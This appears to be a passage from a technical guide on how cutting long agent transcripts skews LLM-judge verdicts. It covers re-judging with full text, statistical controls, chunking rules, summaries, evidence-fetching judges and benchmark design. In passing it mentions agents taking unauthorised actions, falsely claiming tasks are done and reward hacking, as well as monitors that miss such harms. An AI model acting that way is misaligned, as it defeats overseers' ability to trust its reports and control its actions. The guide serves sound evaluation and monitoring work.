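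A judge's verdict may not be based on the text it quotes, even when the quotation matches. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested judges that could decline to take a side when the evidence pointed both ways, but often took one anyway. When these judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling, they usually listed evidence that contradicted the verdict they then gave. Two open-weight judges did this less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

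### Re-judging with everything else unchanged

The full-text grading should use the same dated model version, prompt, temperature, and verdict-extraction program as the original grading. If the original verdict combined several gradings, the new one should combine the same number by the same rule.

Even the rule for ties can matter. Im's judge graded each conversation twice and passed it if the two grades disagreed. Counting these ties as fails instead lowered the number of forbidden database changes it passed from 11 to 10, the same reduction as restoring all the missing text.

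Stored verdicts make a poor baseline if the software has changed since, as it did in Mohammadi's experiment. After the Ollama update, the reply-only judge matched its earlier verdicts on only 289 of 400 runs, while the judge that read every step matched on 392. An evaluator can avoid this by grading the shortened and full versions in the same session, in mixed order. Any software change then affects both versions, so the difference between their verdicts comes from the text.

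Before counting flips, the evaluator should check the raw verdicts for impossible results. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judge that appeared to find no wrong answers when it graded a small model on a trivia test. The program that read the judge's output searched for "CORRECT" first, and found it inside every "INCORRECT". The researchers had kept the transcripts, so they only had to grade them again.

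A missing verdict needs its own category. Im's software counts an unreadable reply as a fail, so a judge that returns an unreadable reply to a longer input would appear to have changed its verdict.

### How many verdicts change by chance

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI judges to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that question. This probably overstates the variation due to chance alone, because Yagubyan also varied the order of the two answers, and one of the judges tended to prefer whichever came first. The answers were also deliberately close in quality.

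Questions varied widely around this average. About three in ten received the same verdict all 50 times, while for the least stable question, 56% of gradings differed from its most common verdict. The chance of a flip therefore depends heavily on which transcripts the evaluator tests, so a flip rate from another dataset can't replace step 4.

A lower temperature reduces the noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 11 judges score essays repeatedly, and temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. But if an evaluator lowers the temperature only for the test, the judge being tested is no longer the one that produced the original verdicts. It is better to keep the original temperature and repeat the grading more times.

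### Why the test needs negatives

Suppose a judge looks for violations in 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain one. Each time it grades a transcript, it has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether or not text is missing. In the first grading, it returns about 140 positives, made up of 95 of the 100 real violations and 45 false alarms.

The evaluator then re-judges these 140 positives with the full text. About 43 of the 45 false alarms turn negative, because the judge is unlikely to make the same random mistake twice, and so do about 5 of the real violations, by mistake. In total, 48 positives flip, or 34%. Truncation caused none of the 140 positives, but an evaluator who stopped there could report that it had caused a third of them.

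This is regression to the mean. Selecting the positives also selects transcripts that were graded "violation" partly by chance, and random variation in a second grading need not favor the same verdict. About 48 of the 860 negatives turn positive for the same reason, so the total stays at 140.

The 34% flip rate should be compared with the rate from re-judging the same 140 shortened transcripts, where about 34% would also flip. Subtracting the judge's general error rate instead would still leave a large effect that doesn't exist, because two gradings disagree on only 9.5% of all 1,000 transcripts.

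That control makes the estimate for the positives fair, but it doesn't measure how missing text affected the negatives. Truncation can hide a violation as well as create the appearance of one, and the published re-judging experiments found that verdicts flipped in both directions. Without re-judging the negatives, an evaluator can't tell whether truncation raised the number of reported violations or only changed which transcripts were flagged.

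Negatives usually outnumber positives, so a random sample is often enough to start with. The evaluator must record what share of each group the sample covers and weight the results accordingly, as Im did for the 120 human-labelled conversations.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge checks 400 truncated transcripts for unauthorised actions and returns 80 positives and 320 negatives. The evaluator reruns the judge on the 80 positives, once with the full transcripts and once with the same truncated ones. With the full transcripts, 20 flip to negative. With the truncated ones, 3 flip, including 2 that also flip with the full transcripts.

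| | Still positive on repetition | Negative on repetition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still positive with full text | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| Negative with full text | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 3 | 80 |

The flip rate is 25% with the full text and 3.75% on repetition. The difference, 17 of 80 positives (about 21%), estimates how many flip because the judge received a longer and more complete text.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. It excludes the 61 transcripts that had the same result in both re-gradings, because they aren't evidence for either explanation, and uses only the 19 that flipped in just one. If the full text made no difference, each of these 19 would be equally likely to have flipped in either re-grading, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as the actual 18 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 19) / 2¹⁹, or about 0.00008. Chance is therefore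 a very poor explanation.

The evaluator should also report how large the effect might be. If *b* transcripts flip only with the full text, *c* flip only on repetition, and *n* is the number of transcripts, an approximate 95% interval for the excess is:

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 18, *c* = 1 and *n* = 80, the interval runs from 12% to 31%. The overlap between the two sets of flips affects the results slightly. If none of the 3 chance flips had been among the 20, the split would be 20 to 3, the probability would be 0.0005, and the interval would run from 10% to 32%.

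Both calculations assume that the transcripts are independent. Im's 2,160 conversations came from 90 tasks, 24 per task, and conversations about the same task tend to go wrong in the same way. Im therefore calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks instead of single conversations. An evaluator whose 80 positives came from ten tasks should do the same, and will usually get a wider interval.

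The evaluator then re-judges a random 80 of the 320 negatives. With the full text, 4 turn positive, and 1 other turns positive when the judgment is repeated. The excess of 3 in 80 scales up to 12 in 320. With the full text, the judge would therefore lose about 17 positives and gain about 12, so the total would fall only from 80 to 75.

The estimate for the negatives is weak. A split of 4 to 1 gives p = 0.375 under McNemar's test, and the interval, scaled up to 320 transcripts, runs from a loss of 5 positives to a gain of 29. So the evaluator can conclude that many of the positives depended on the longer input, but not that truncation raised the total number of positives. Re-judging the other 240 negatives would narrow the interval.

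About 3 of the 20 flips would probably have happened anyway, but the evaluator can't tell which ones from the count. To find out, the evaluator can grade the full and shortened versions of each flipped transcript several more times. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 gradings for the majority verdict to match the 50-grading verdict with 95% probability. If a transcript is positive in 10 of 11 gradings of the shortened version and negative in 10 of 11 gradings of the full version, its verdict clearly depends on the change in input.

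### Separating content from length

A full transcript differs from a shortened one in length as well as content. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can put neutral text of the same length where the missing text was. If the judge changes its verdict as often with the neutral text as with the restored text, the missing content is not the reason.

Suppose that 20 of the 80 positives flip with the full text, 6 with neutral text, and 3 on repetition. Length then accounts for about 3 flips beyond chance, and content for about 14, or 17.5% of the positives. McNemar's test works here too, with the neutral version in place of the repetition.

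Neutral text is particularly useful at temperature 0, where a judge may return the same verdict every time it receives the same input, so step 4 finds no flips. A borderline verdict can still change when anything in the input changes, even an irrelevant sentence, and the neutral version can reveal this instability.

The choice of neutral text can affect the result. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small open models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time when the added text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, even at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. It was right only 11% to 21% of the time when the added sentences had the same form as the one with the code. Most of this drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for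 the same thing.

Whitespace can create a length effect that ordinary text doesn't, so it isn't a neutral filler. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models did worse on longer inputs even when the filler was only whitespace, and concluded that length itself was the cause. Liu compared whitespace with ordinary text on a multiple-choice test. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 36.0% with whitespace, but only to 57.5% with neutral text. These are small models, and finding a code is much easier than judging a conversation, so a judge may still be sensitive to length even with ordinary filler.

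In a transcript, filler messages from another conversation with the same agent would look natural, but they could contain another customer's identity check or approval. The judge might count these as evidence, just as similar-looking text misled Laya more than office notices did. Repeating messages from the same transcript is no better, because a second refund message could look like a second refund. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses unrelated Wikipedia and news prose as its most neutral filler. An evaluator could put such prose in a tool result that is irrelevant to the rubric and keep any "[trimmed]" marker where it was.

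Adding neutral text can change the correct answer to some questions. If the judge must decide whether most of the agent's messages were rude, twenty added polite messages would make the verdict false for a reason unrelated to the missing text. Padding inside a tool result avoids this because it doesn't change the number of agent messages.

### Finding the passage that changes the verdict

If the verdict flips when the full text is supplied, the evaluator can restore the missing text in steps to look for the passage responsible. If truncation kept only the start, each step adds the next message. If it kept only the end, each step adds the preceding message. If tool results were capped, the evaluator can restore them one at a time.

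Restoring whole messages is best, because part of a decisive passage can have only part of its effect. When Khan and T gradually moved the evidence into Laya's window, the version trained on long texts was 28% accurate with none of the evidence visible, 48% with two fifths visible, and 76% with all of it visible.

If 64 messages are missing, adding them back one at a time takes up to 64 gradings, while a binary search takes 6. The search restores half of the missing messages, checks whether the verdict has changed, and continues with whichever half must contain the change.

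A binary search works only if the verdict changes once. Suppose the judge has to decide whether an agent left a customer's account locked. The agent locks the account in the visible part, unlocks it in missing message 30, locks it again by mistake in message 45, and unlocks it in message 60. The search starts by adding the first 32 missing messages, which makes the verdict negative, and eventually identifies message 30. But the final verdict is negative because of message 60. This problem is especially likely with claims about how a conversation ended, so for them the evaluator should add the messages one by one.

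Chance flips can also make a binary search fail, because a single wrong verdict sends it into the wrong half. If each grading has a 4% chance of a wrong verdict, a search with 6 steps fails about 22% of the time. Taking the majority of three gradings at each step lowers this to about 3% but requires three times as many gradings. The real failure rates are probably higher, since a verdict is likely to be least stable near the point where it changes.

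Restoring the middle of a transcript also moves the beginning and the end further apart. The released version of Laya favoured the earlier of two conflicting texts 900 tokens apart, even when it received both. When Khan and T put such texts side by side, it followed the later one in 68% of cases. A flip can therefore come from the added distance between two passages that the judge could already see. The neutral-text version in step 5 would reveal this.

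An evaluator can test a candidate passage with two more gradings, one of the shortened text with only that passage added and one of the full text with only that passage removed. For the order change that Im's verifier rejected, the evaluator would add the line with the pending status to the digest and, separately, delete it from the complete conversation. If the verdict changes both times, it depends on the passage. If only the removal changes the verdict, the judge probably needs the passage together with other omitted text.

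### What zero flips can rule out

If none of the positives flip, the true flip rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no flips in *n* transcripts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so seeing no flips rules out a rate above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

The limit is about 15% with 20 transcripts, which is too high to be reassuring. It falls to just under 4% with 80 and to 1% with 300. Even at 1%, up to 100 of 10,000 positives from shortened transcripts could have depended on the missing text.

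Zero flips can also mean that nothing the judge reads can affect the final verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored each test conversation, and separate software, the gate, decided whether the conversation had failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. By the 3/*n* rule, with *n* = 23, the gate would catch at most 13% of such defects.

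The judge had often detected the problems. It wrote notes on suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described a fault in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed an order. But its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it classified 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent gave no response, raised an error or broke a fixed rule.

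Re-judging those conversations with more text could not have changed any of the gate's verdicts. An evaluator can check for this problem by adding an obvious violation to a few clean transcripts and seeing whether the final verdict changes.

### When the full-text verdict is wrong

When a judge's verdict flips, the new verdict may be the wrong one. Judges make many mistakes on long inputs even when nothing is missing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which compares judges' verdicts with those of experts on documents averaging 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. The best combination of model and instructions agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time, and the average over 32 combinations was 56.4%. Choosing at random between two documents would score about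 50%.

In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences addressed the orientation. Qwen3-Max received the whole answer but missed this weakness and gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

Length explains only part of the judges' difficulty in LongJudgeBench. Accuracy generally fell as documents got longer on three of the six datasets, but on the other three it peaked at a medium length, differed between judges or sometimes rose. The benchmark also counts a prompt that overflows the context window as a wrong answer, so some of the errors are missing verdicts. Because it tests documents rather than conversations, its results don't give the error rate for a full transcript, but they do show that an evaluator can't assume the full-text verdict is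 correct.

If a judge consistently returns "violation" on the truncated transcript and "no violation" on the full one, and adding neutral text instead doesn't have the same effect, the original verdict depended on the omitted text. This holds even if the agent did commit a violation and the judge missed it in the longer transcript. That possibility is a more serious problem for counting false positives, because the original verdict would then have been correct.

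An unchanged verdict does not confirm a positive either, even if the judge repeats it every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and found two that were highly consistent between repeats but strongly favoured an answer because of its position.

### Having people read the transcripts

People therefore have to read some transcripts in full. They should read every transcript whose verdict flipped, since these are few and the judge's two verdicts on them conflict, and a random sample of those whose verdicts stayed the same.

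In the worked example, suppose they read all 20 flipped positives and find that 15 were false positives. In the other 5, the original verdict was right and the full-text verdict was wrong. They also read 20 of the 60 positives that did not flip and find 4 false positives, which scales up to about 12 of the 60. The 80 positives then include about 27 false ones, and re-judging would have missed about 12 of them. The estimate of 12 is rough, because finding 4 in a sample of 20 is compatible with anything from about 5 to 25 false positives among the 60.

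The review process in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for this step. The benchmark tests agents in a simulated company with systems such as Slack and Zendesk. Code, not an LLM judge, flags runs that may contain a violation. A person then reads every flagged run in order, including what each tool call returned and what the agent wrote before and after a refusal. The reviewer's decision overrules the code. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, reviewers confirmed violations in 918.

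Sadon and colleagues also wrote rules for difficult cases and applied them to every model. For example, an agent may try to update a record and tell the customer in the same turn that the update is done. If the system then refuses the update, the message doesn't count as a false claim, because the agent could not yet have known. The message does count if the agent never tried the update. A reader needs the exact order of events to tell these cases apart. It is safer to settle the rules before reading the runs, because rules added after a first version of the results reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%.

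The Era by Eon process has two gaps that an evaluator testing for truncation should close. People read only the flagged runs, so they can remove false positives but can't find violations that the code missed. Only one person read each flagged run, except for the examples quoted in the paper.

A second reader catches many defects that the first misses. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently look for defects in 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. They disagreed on another 8, and in 7 of those the defect was real and one reader had missed it.

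The readers should have the complete transcript, and shouldn't know what the judge decided or which transcripts flipped. Im's two annotators worked this way, without seeing any automatic verdict. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84% of conversations, but on whether it had followed company policy in only 65%. They then agreed that only the final state had to comply, so mistakes the agent had corrected didn't count. When they graded policy compliance again under this rule, agreement rose to 74%. They settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting and wrote down the reason for each decision.

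## Ways to judge conversations that are too long

If a transcript doesn't fit in the judge's prompt, the evaluator has four alternatives to cutting it at a fixed length. Each prevents some false positives and leaves others.

| Method | What the judge reads | What comes out | Cost | False positives that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger context window | the whole transcript at once | one verdict | one full reading | ordinary mistakes on long inputs |
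| Chunks | every part, but separately | a verdict per chunk, combined by a rule | one full reading, plus the rubric for each chunk | chance errors that add up, and claims that depend on more than one chunk |
| Summary or compressed record | a shorter version of the transcript | one verdict | one full reading to shorten it, then a short one | whatever the shorter version omits or distorts |
| Fetching on request | the passages it asks for | one verdict and a log of what it opened | grows with the number of requests | passages it never opened or misread |

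### A larger context window

Switching to a judge with a larger context window is the simplest option, and the only one that shows the judge the whole original transcript at once. The judge can then check claims that depend on two distant messages, such as an action and the permission for it. The remaining false positives are the judge's own mistakes, which were common on long documents in LongJudgeBench.

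If the larger window means a different model, the evaluator should first compare the two models on transcripts that fit in either.

Some records are too long for any current context window. A coding agent such as Claude Code can run several sub-agents in parallel, and Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* notes that such a session can total tens of millions of tokens. A million-token window would hold at most a tenth of that.

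### Splitting the transcript into chunks

Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, splits long ones automatically. Meridian Labs (2026) added this feature in version 0.4.20, on 16 March. The UK AI Security Institute built the tool with Meridian Labs, according to NIST, the US standards agency. *Running Scout Scans* describes how the evaluator METR uses it to look for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) in finished evaluations.

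Scout splits a transcript into chunks that each fit in 80% of the judge's available context, sends every chunk with the same prompt, and combines the answers. With a 200,000-token window, a 900,000-token transcript becomes about six chunks. At $3 per million input tokens, reading them costs $2.70, and repeating a 2,000-token rubric six times adds less than four cents.

The rule for combining the chunks' answers matters more than the price. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* lists the available rules, and the default depends on the form of the answer. For a yes-or-no question, Scout marks the whole transcript "yes" if the answer for any chunk is "yes". It averages numbers, takes the most common label, and uses another LLM call to merge free text. An evaluator can choose a different rule or write one, and often should, because the right rule depends on the kind of claim.

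### How errors add up under "any chunk positive"

The "any" rule suits a claim that something occurred, since one chunk can prove it, but each extra chunk adds another chance of a false positive. If the judge wrongly flags a clean chunk with probability *a*, and its errors are independent across chunks, the probability of at least one false positive in *m* clean chunks is 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ. With an error rate of 2% and 10 chunks, that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%.

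| Chunks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transcripts wrongly flagged | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 63.6% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 ten-chunk transcripts contain a violation and the judge finds all 50. It also flags about 174 of the 950 clean transcripts, so only 22% of its positives are true. If its false positive rate were 2% per transcript instead of 2% per chunk, it would flag 19 clean transcripts, and 72% of its positives would be true.

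Independence is a strong assumption because chunks of one transcript share an agent, a task and a set of tools. A judge that misreads a tool's output in one chunk may misread it in all of them. The false positive rate for ten chunks would stay at 2% if the errors always coincided and rise to 20% if they never did.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* reports false alarms under the "any" rule, although with two judges instead of chunks. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had one judge read the agent's record and another inspect the files and settings the agent had left behind. On 86 harmless runs, the first judge raised 6 false alarms and the second raised 14. Flagging a run when either judge did so gave 15 false alarms, because the second judge also flagged five of the first judge's six. If their errors had been independent, the total would have been about 19.

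An evaluator can measure the combined false positive rate by running the chunked judge on long transcripts known to be clean. If the rate is too high, the evaluator can require two positive chunks before flagging a transcript, which lowers the 18.3% to 1.6% but misses any violation confined to one chunk. It is usually better to have a judge reread each flagged chunk with the user's request, the policy and the earlier messages.

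### Claims that need more than one chunk

The "any" rule fails for a claim that something never occurred, even if the judge labels every chunk correctly. Suppose an agent checks a customer's identity in the first of ten chunks, and the judge has to determine whether the agent failed to do so. The other nine chunks contain no check, so the judge can correctly return "yes" for each of them, and the "any" rule then produces a false positive for the whole conversation.

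The evaluator should instead ask whether each chunk contains an identity check, and report a failure only if every answer is no. If the judge misses a real check 10% of the time and wrongly reports one in 2% of the other chunks, the false-positive rate for a conversation of ten chunks is 0.10 × 0.98⁹, or 8.3%. Errors across chunks now accumulate as false negatives. When the agent skipped the check, there is an 18.3% chance that the judge wrongly reports one in at least one chunk and clears the agent.

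Other claims need other rules.

| Claim | How to combine the chunks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "X occurred" | positive if any chunk is positive | errors add up, and another chunk may change what X means |
| "X occurred without permission" | list the actions and permissions in every chunk, then match them | the judge may overlook a permission or match it to the wrong action |
| "X never occurred" | ask whether X occurred, and return a positive only if every chunk says no | a single overlooked X |
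| "It ended in X" | use the last chunk that shows a change in X | the judge may overlook the last change |
| "Mostly X" | count the messages showing X in each chunk and add the counts | the judge may apply a different standard in each chunk |
| "Drifted towards X" | compare the chunks' scores in order | same |

A majority vote across chunks is a poor substitute for counting messages. If three chunks of ten messages contain 6, 6 and 0 rude messages, two of the three chunks are mostly rude, but only 12 of the 30 messages are rude.

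Scout's defaults can go wrong in the same way. One of Meridian Labs' example yes-or-no questions is "Was the overall task completed successfully?" If Scout had to split a transcript into chunks, a single chunk in which the task looked finished would make the answer "yes", even if the agent broke its own work in the next chunk. Using the last chunk's answer would be better, provided the judge also received the original request.

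Overlapping the chunks helps when related passages are close together. If each chunk repeats the last 20 messages of the one before, an action and a permission ten messages apart will appear together in at least one chunk. An overlap of half a chunk turns 10 chunks into 19, which almost doubles the cost and would raise the false-positive rate to 31.9% if the errors were independent. Overlap doesn't help when the user gave permission 300 messages earlier. Reading in overlapping windows was the most accurate method in Khan and T's comparison for Laya, but the evidence in those documents was all in one place.

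Repeating the user's request, the permissions and the policy at the top of every chunk would prevent more of these errors. By default, however, Scout leaves out system messages, where an operator may have authorised the action being judged. This can cause a false positive even in a short transcript.

Sub-agents create a similar problem. With Scout's timeline option on, the judge assesses each sub-agent's conversation separately, and Scout doesn't combine the results. If the user gave permission in the main conversation, a sub-agent may appear to act without it. Scout also skips single-turn helpers, such as one that checks shell commands before they run, so the judge could wrongly conclude that the agent's commands weren't checked.

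### Summaries and compressed records

A summary saves money when several judges or rubrics can reuse it. Asking 20 questions about a 150,000-token transcript takes 3 million input tokens, or $9 at $3 per million. Reading the transcript once to write a 2,000-token summary, then asking the questions about the summary, takes 190,000 input tokens, or 57 cents.

Summarising a long conversation means choosing what to keep before the judge sees anything. "The agent cancelled the order" may accurately summarise ten messages but omit the customer's confirmation. Unlike a fixed cut, a summary can lose details from any part of the conversation, and it still reads as a complete account. A judge's claim that something never happened is therefore unsupported unless the summariser was required to record every instance of it.

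The evaluated agent may also have compressed its own earlier messages into a summary to free up context, as long-running agents often do. By default, Scout reconstructs the conversation from before and after each compression. With its "last" setting, the judge receives only the part after the final compression, so its only record of earlier events may be the agent's summary.

In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well compressed records preserve evidence that an agent's run was unsafe. They compared their system with MAGE, which keeps notes of up to 512 tokens and updates them as the run proceeds. MAGE may therefore discard an early detail before later events show why it matters.

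TRACE compresses the run only after it has ended. Its Compressor reads the whole run and produces 16 vectors, which are lists of numbers that a person can't read. Its Reader then receives the original run followed by these vectors, and returns the probability that the run was unsafe. Because the vectors supplement the text rather than replace it, TRACE doesn't solve the problem of a transcript too long to fit, and Hong and colleagues capped the original text at 32,000 tokens for every method.

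They sorted cases from a pool of 500 in LongSafety, a benchmark of long texts, by how the evidence was distributed:

- **Sparse:** at most three decisive passages, surrounded by harmless text.
- **Delayed:** an early clue and a consequence at least four turns later, which the judge has to connect.
- **Compositional:** two or more passages that are harmless separately and unsafe together.

They left out cases that mixed these patterns. The table compares MAGE and TRACE with the same 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to classify the original text. A positive is a verdict of "unsafe". The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the reported recall and F1 (a score that combines precision and recall).

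| Evidence | Accuracy: fine-tuned model | Accuracy: MAGE | Accuracy: TRACE | False share of positives: MAGE | False share of positives: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 57.2% | 61.3% | 70.1% | 38% | 31% |
| Delayed | 54.1% | 51.8% | 71.2% | 49% | 30% |
| Compositional | 51.5% | 49.6% | 69.5% | 52% | 32% |

MAGE's notes worked best when a few passages were enough to decide the verdict. When the judge had to connect passages, about half of MAGE's positives were false, and it was no more accurate than the model without notes. This fits the concern about summarising too early, but MAGE and TRACE differ in more than timing, and TRACE's compressor was trained for this task.

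In a separate test, Hong and colleagues added the paragraphs of long documents in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. As the text grew from nothing to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's safety score fell from about 78% to 55%, and TRACE's from 79% to 76%. Because the most relevant paragraphs were there from early on, much of MAGE's drop probably came from less relevant text reducing their influence.

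TRACE still produces false positives when no input is missing. It flagged an agent that set up a rule to disarm a home alarm, although the user had asked for the rule. It also flagged an agent that only read a malicious file and correctly identified it as malicious. Its peak memory use was 31.9 GB, compared with 15.4 GB for the fine-tuned model. Evaluators also can't check whether the vectors kept the decisive passage, as they could with a written summary, because the vectors aren't human-readable.

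### Judges that fetch their own evidence

The judges described so far receive a fixed input. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent-as-a-judge as one that carries out checks and uses their results. At least one check has to obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reassess a judgment in light of another check. This definition excludes several judges voting on the same transcript, as well as a chunked judge that only applies the "any" rule.

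For a long transcript, the evaluator could give the judge tools to list the messages, search them and open any of them in full. The closest large test is *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared judges with and without tools on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. For the last three, the researchers replayed each run so the judge could inspect what the agent had left behind. On the office tasks, the judge could also open any earlier step of the run.

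A positive here is a verdict that the agent succeeded. Giving the judges tools raised their average F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows how often each judge marked failed work as successful, first without tools and then with them.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 39.8% → 17.7% | 44.3% → 40.6% |
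| Deep web search | 39.3% → 37.0% | 20.6% → 36.1% |
| Files | 42.3% → 38.0% | 49.8% → 49.3% |
| Databases | 45.9% → 34.6% | 69.8% → 56.6% |
| Slides | 14.3% → 15.9% | 11.1% → 11.1% |
| Text documents | 38.9% → 27.8% | 38.9% → 27.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 36.8% → 8.8% | 33.3% → 19.3% |

False positives usually fell, but by much less than the F1 scores suggest. On file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 8.6% of successful runs, down from 30.5%, but still passed about half of the failed ones. On deep web searches, it became more likely to pass both successful and failed runs. Evaluators concerned with false positives should therefore look at them separately from F1.

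Most of the remaining errors occurred after the judge had the evidence. Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors on file tasks to misread tool results and 37% to faulty reasoning from correct evidence. About 7% came from calling the wrong tool or no tool. In one case, the judge confirmed that a required file didn't exist and wrote that the agent had failed to create it, but the recorded verdict was "pass". Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the software extracted the wrong verdict.

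A judge that fetches material can also receive truncated tool results. In *AJ-Bench*'s office tasks, the judge receives a text description of the screen, which the software may shorten and mark with a warning. The prompt says that the marker means only the first part is visible, instructs the judge not to assume anything about the rest, and suggests ways to retrieve it. This is much better than a bare "[trimmed]" because the judge can act on it, although the experiments did not test the instruction separately. For web searches, the model that judges the work first summarises long pages, so the problems with summaries apply here too.

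Setia and colleagues tested whether a judge detects harm better with the agent's record, with tools for inspecting the result, or with both. Of 127 runs with real harm, the record-only judge caught 60% and the tools-only judge caught 78%. Flagging a run when either judge found harm caught 86%.

Each judge missed harms for a different reason. The tools-only judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, even though the record showed the deletion command. The record-only judge missed harms that looked like routine work. A judge that fetches evidence about the final state therefore can't replace one that can read the transcript.

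The judge with both sources investigated less. It averaged 12.6 tool calls across the 150 runs of OS-Harm, a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, while the tools-only judge averaged 24.1. Setia and colleagues regard this as a reason to keep the two judges separate. But the extra calls didn't clearly help on OS-Harm, where the tools-only judge found 39 of the 61 harms and the judge with both sources found 42, with 14 false alarms each. Investigating less is a more serious concern for a judge that starts from a shortened transcript, because it may never open the missing part.

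Fetching passages can cost more than reading everything. With GPT-4.1, one of the judge models Setia and colleagues used, the tools-only version cost $0.51 per run and the version with both sources cost $0.27. Each new request usually resends everything the judge has already fetched. If the judge opens 20 passages of 2,000 tokens one at a time, it reads 40,000 tokens of new text, but the service processes about 420,000 tokens, more than if the judge read a 400,000-token transcript once. Discounts for repeated text would reduce the difference.

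Unlike the other methods, the log of opened passages lets a program check whether the judge read enough to support its verdict. If the judge reports that the agent never asked for permission to take an action, the program can compare the log with the transcript and list every unopened message from before that action. The verdict is unsupported until the judge has read those messages.

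## Building benchmarks whose verdicts do not depend on a cut

Re-judging works only if somebody kept the missing text and the judge can read it. A benchmark's designers can prevent most truncation problems earlier, when they set length limits and decide what to store. They can also report any truncation that remains, so readers know how far to trust each figure.

### Before collecting transcripts

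Designers should measure answer lengths before they set a limit. *DiffAdapt* (2025), a study of how to shorten models' reasoning, ran each model on each benchmark under a generous limit, such as 32,000 tokens, then set the final limit at a round number near the longest answer. For Qwen3-4B, this gave limits of 1,500 tokens on grade-school maths and 18,000 on competition problems, so no single limit would have suited both.

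A similar pilot works for the judge's input if the designer counts tokens in the whole prompt, not just the transcript. The revised judge script in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* finds the longest prompt, adds 25% to its estimated token count and leaves room for the verdict.

If the longest transcripts cost too much to judge in full, the designer can set the limit at a high percentile of transcript length, such as the 99th. The designer should calculate that percentile separately for each model and use the highest value, because a percentile of the pooled transcripts can concentrate the cuts in one model. For example, if five models contribute equal numbers of transcripts, a limit at the pooled 95th percentile cuts 5% of them overall. If one model wrote all the longest transcripts, that limit cuts 25% of that model's transcripts and none of the others'.

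Hard tasks also tend to take more text, so the longest transcripts are not a random sample. *CleanScore* (2026), which describes a method for auditing benchmarks, reports this effect in model answers to maths problems. When truncation fell to zero, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.710 to 0.930, close to its published figure.

Scores can change sharply with the output limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 maths problems under a series of output limits. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens reduced the share of answers that hit it from 59.2% to 3.0% and increased accuracy from 51.55% to 92.04%. Doubling the limit again added only about one percentage point.

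Raising the limit doesn't always eliminate truncation. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of how models search for structurally similar problems, successive increases lowered the truncation rate from 80% to 50% and then to 31%. The remaining cases probably had as much to do with the difficulty of the problems as with the limit. After every generation run, the project now checks why each answer stopped.

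That check requires logging stop reasons along with the full text and token counts. The original release of the Indian financial benchmark had no stop reasons, so nobody could tell from it how many answers had hit a generation limit. The models had to be run again, and by then one of the twelve, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no longer available to new users.

A designer can also generate answers once under a high token limit and apply lower limits afterwards. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding models, let Qwen3.8-27B write up to 250,000 tokens and then counted every answer that reached 128,000 as having hit the lower limit, so the same runs show what happens under both limits.

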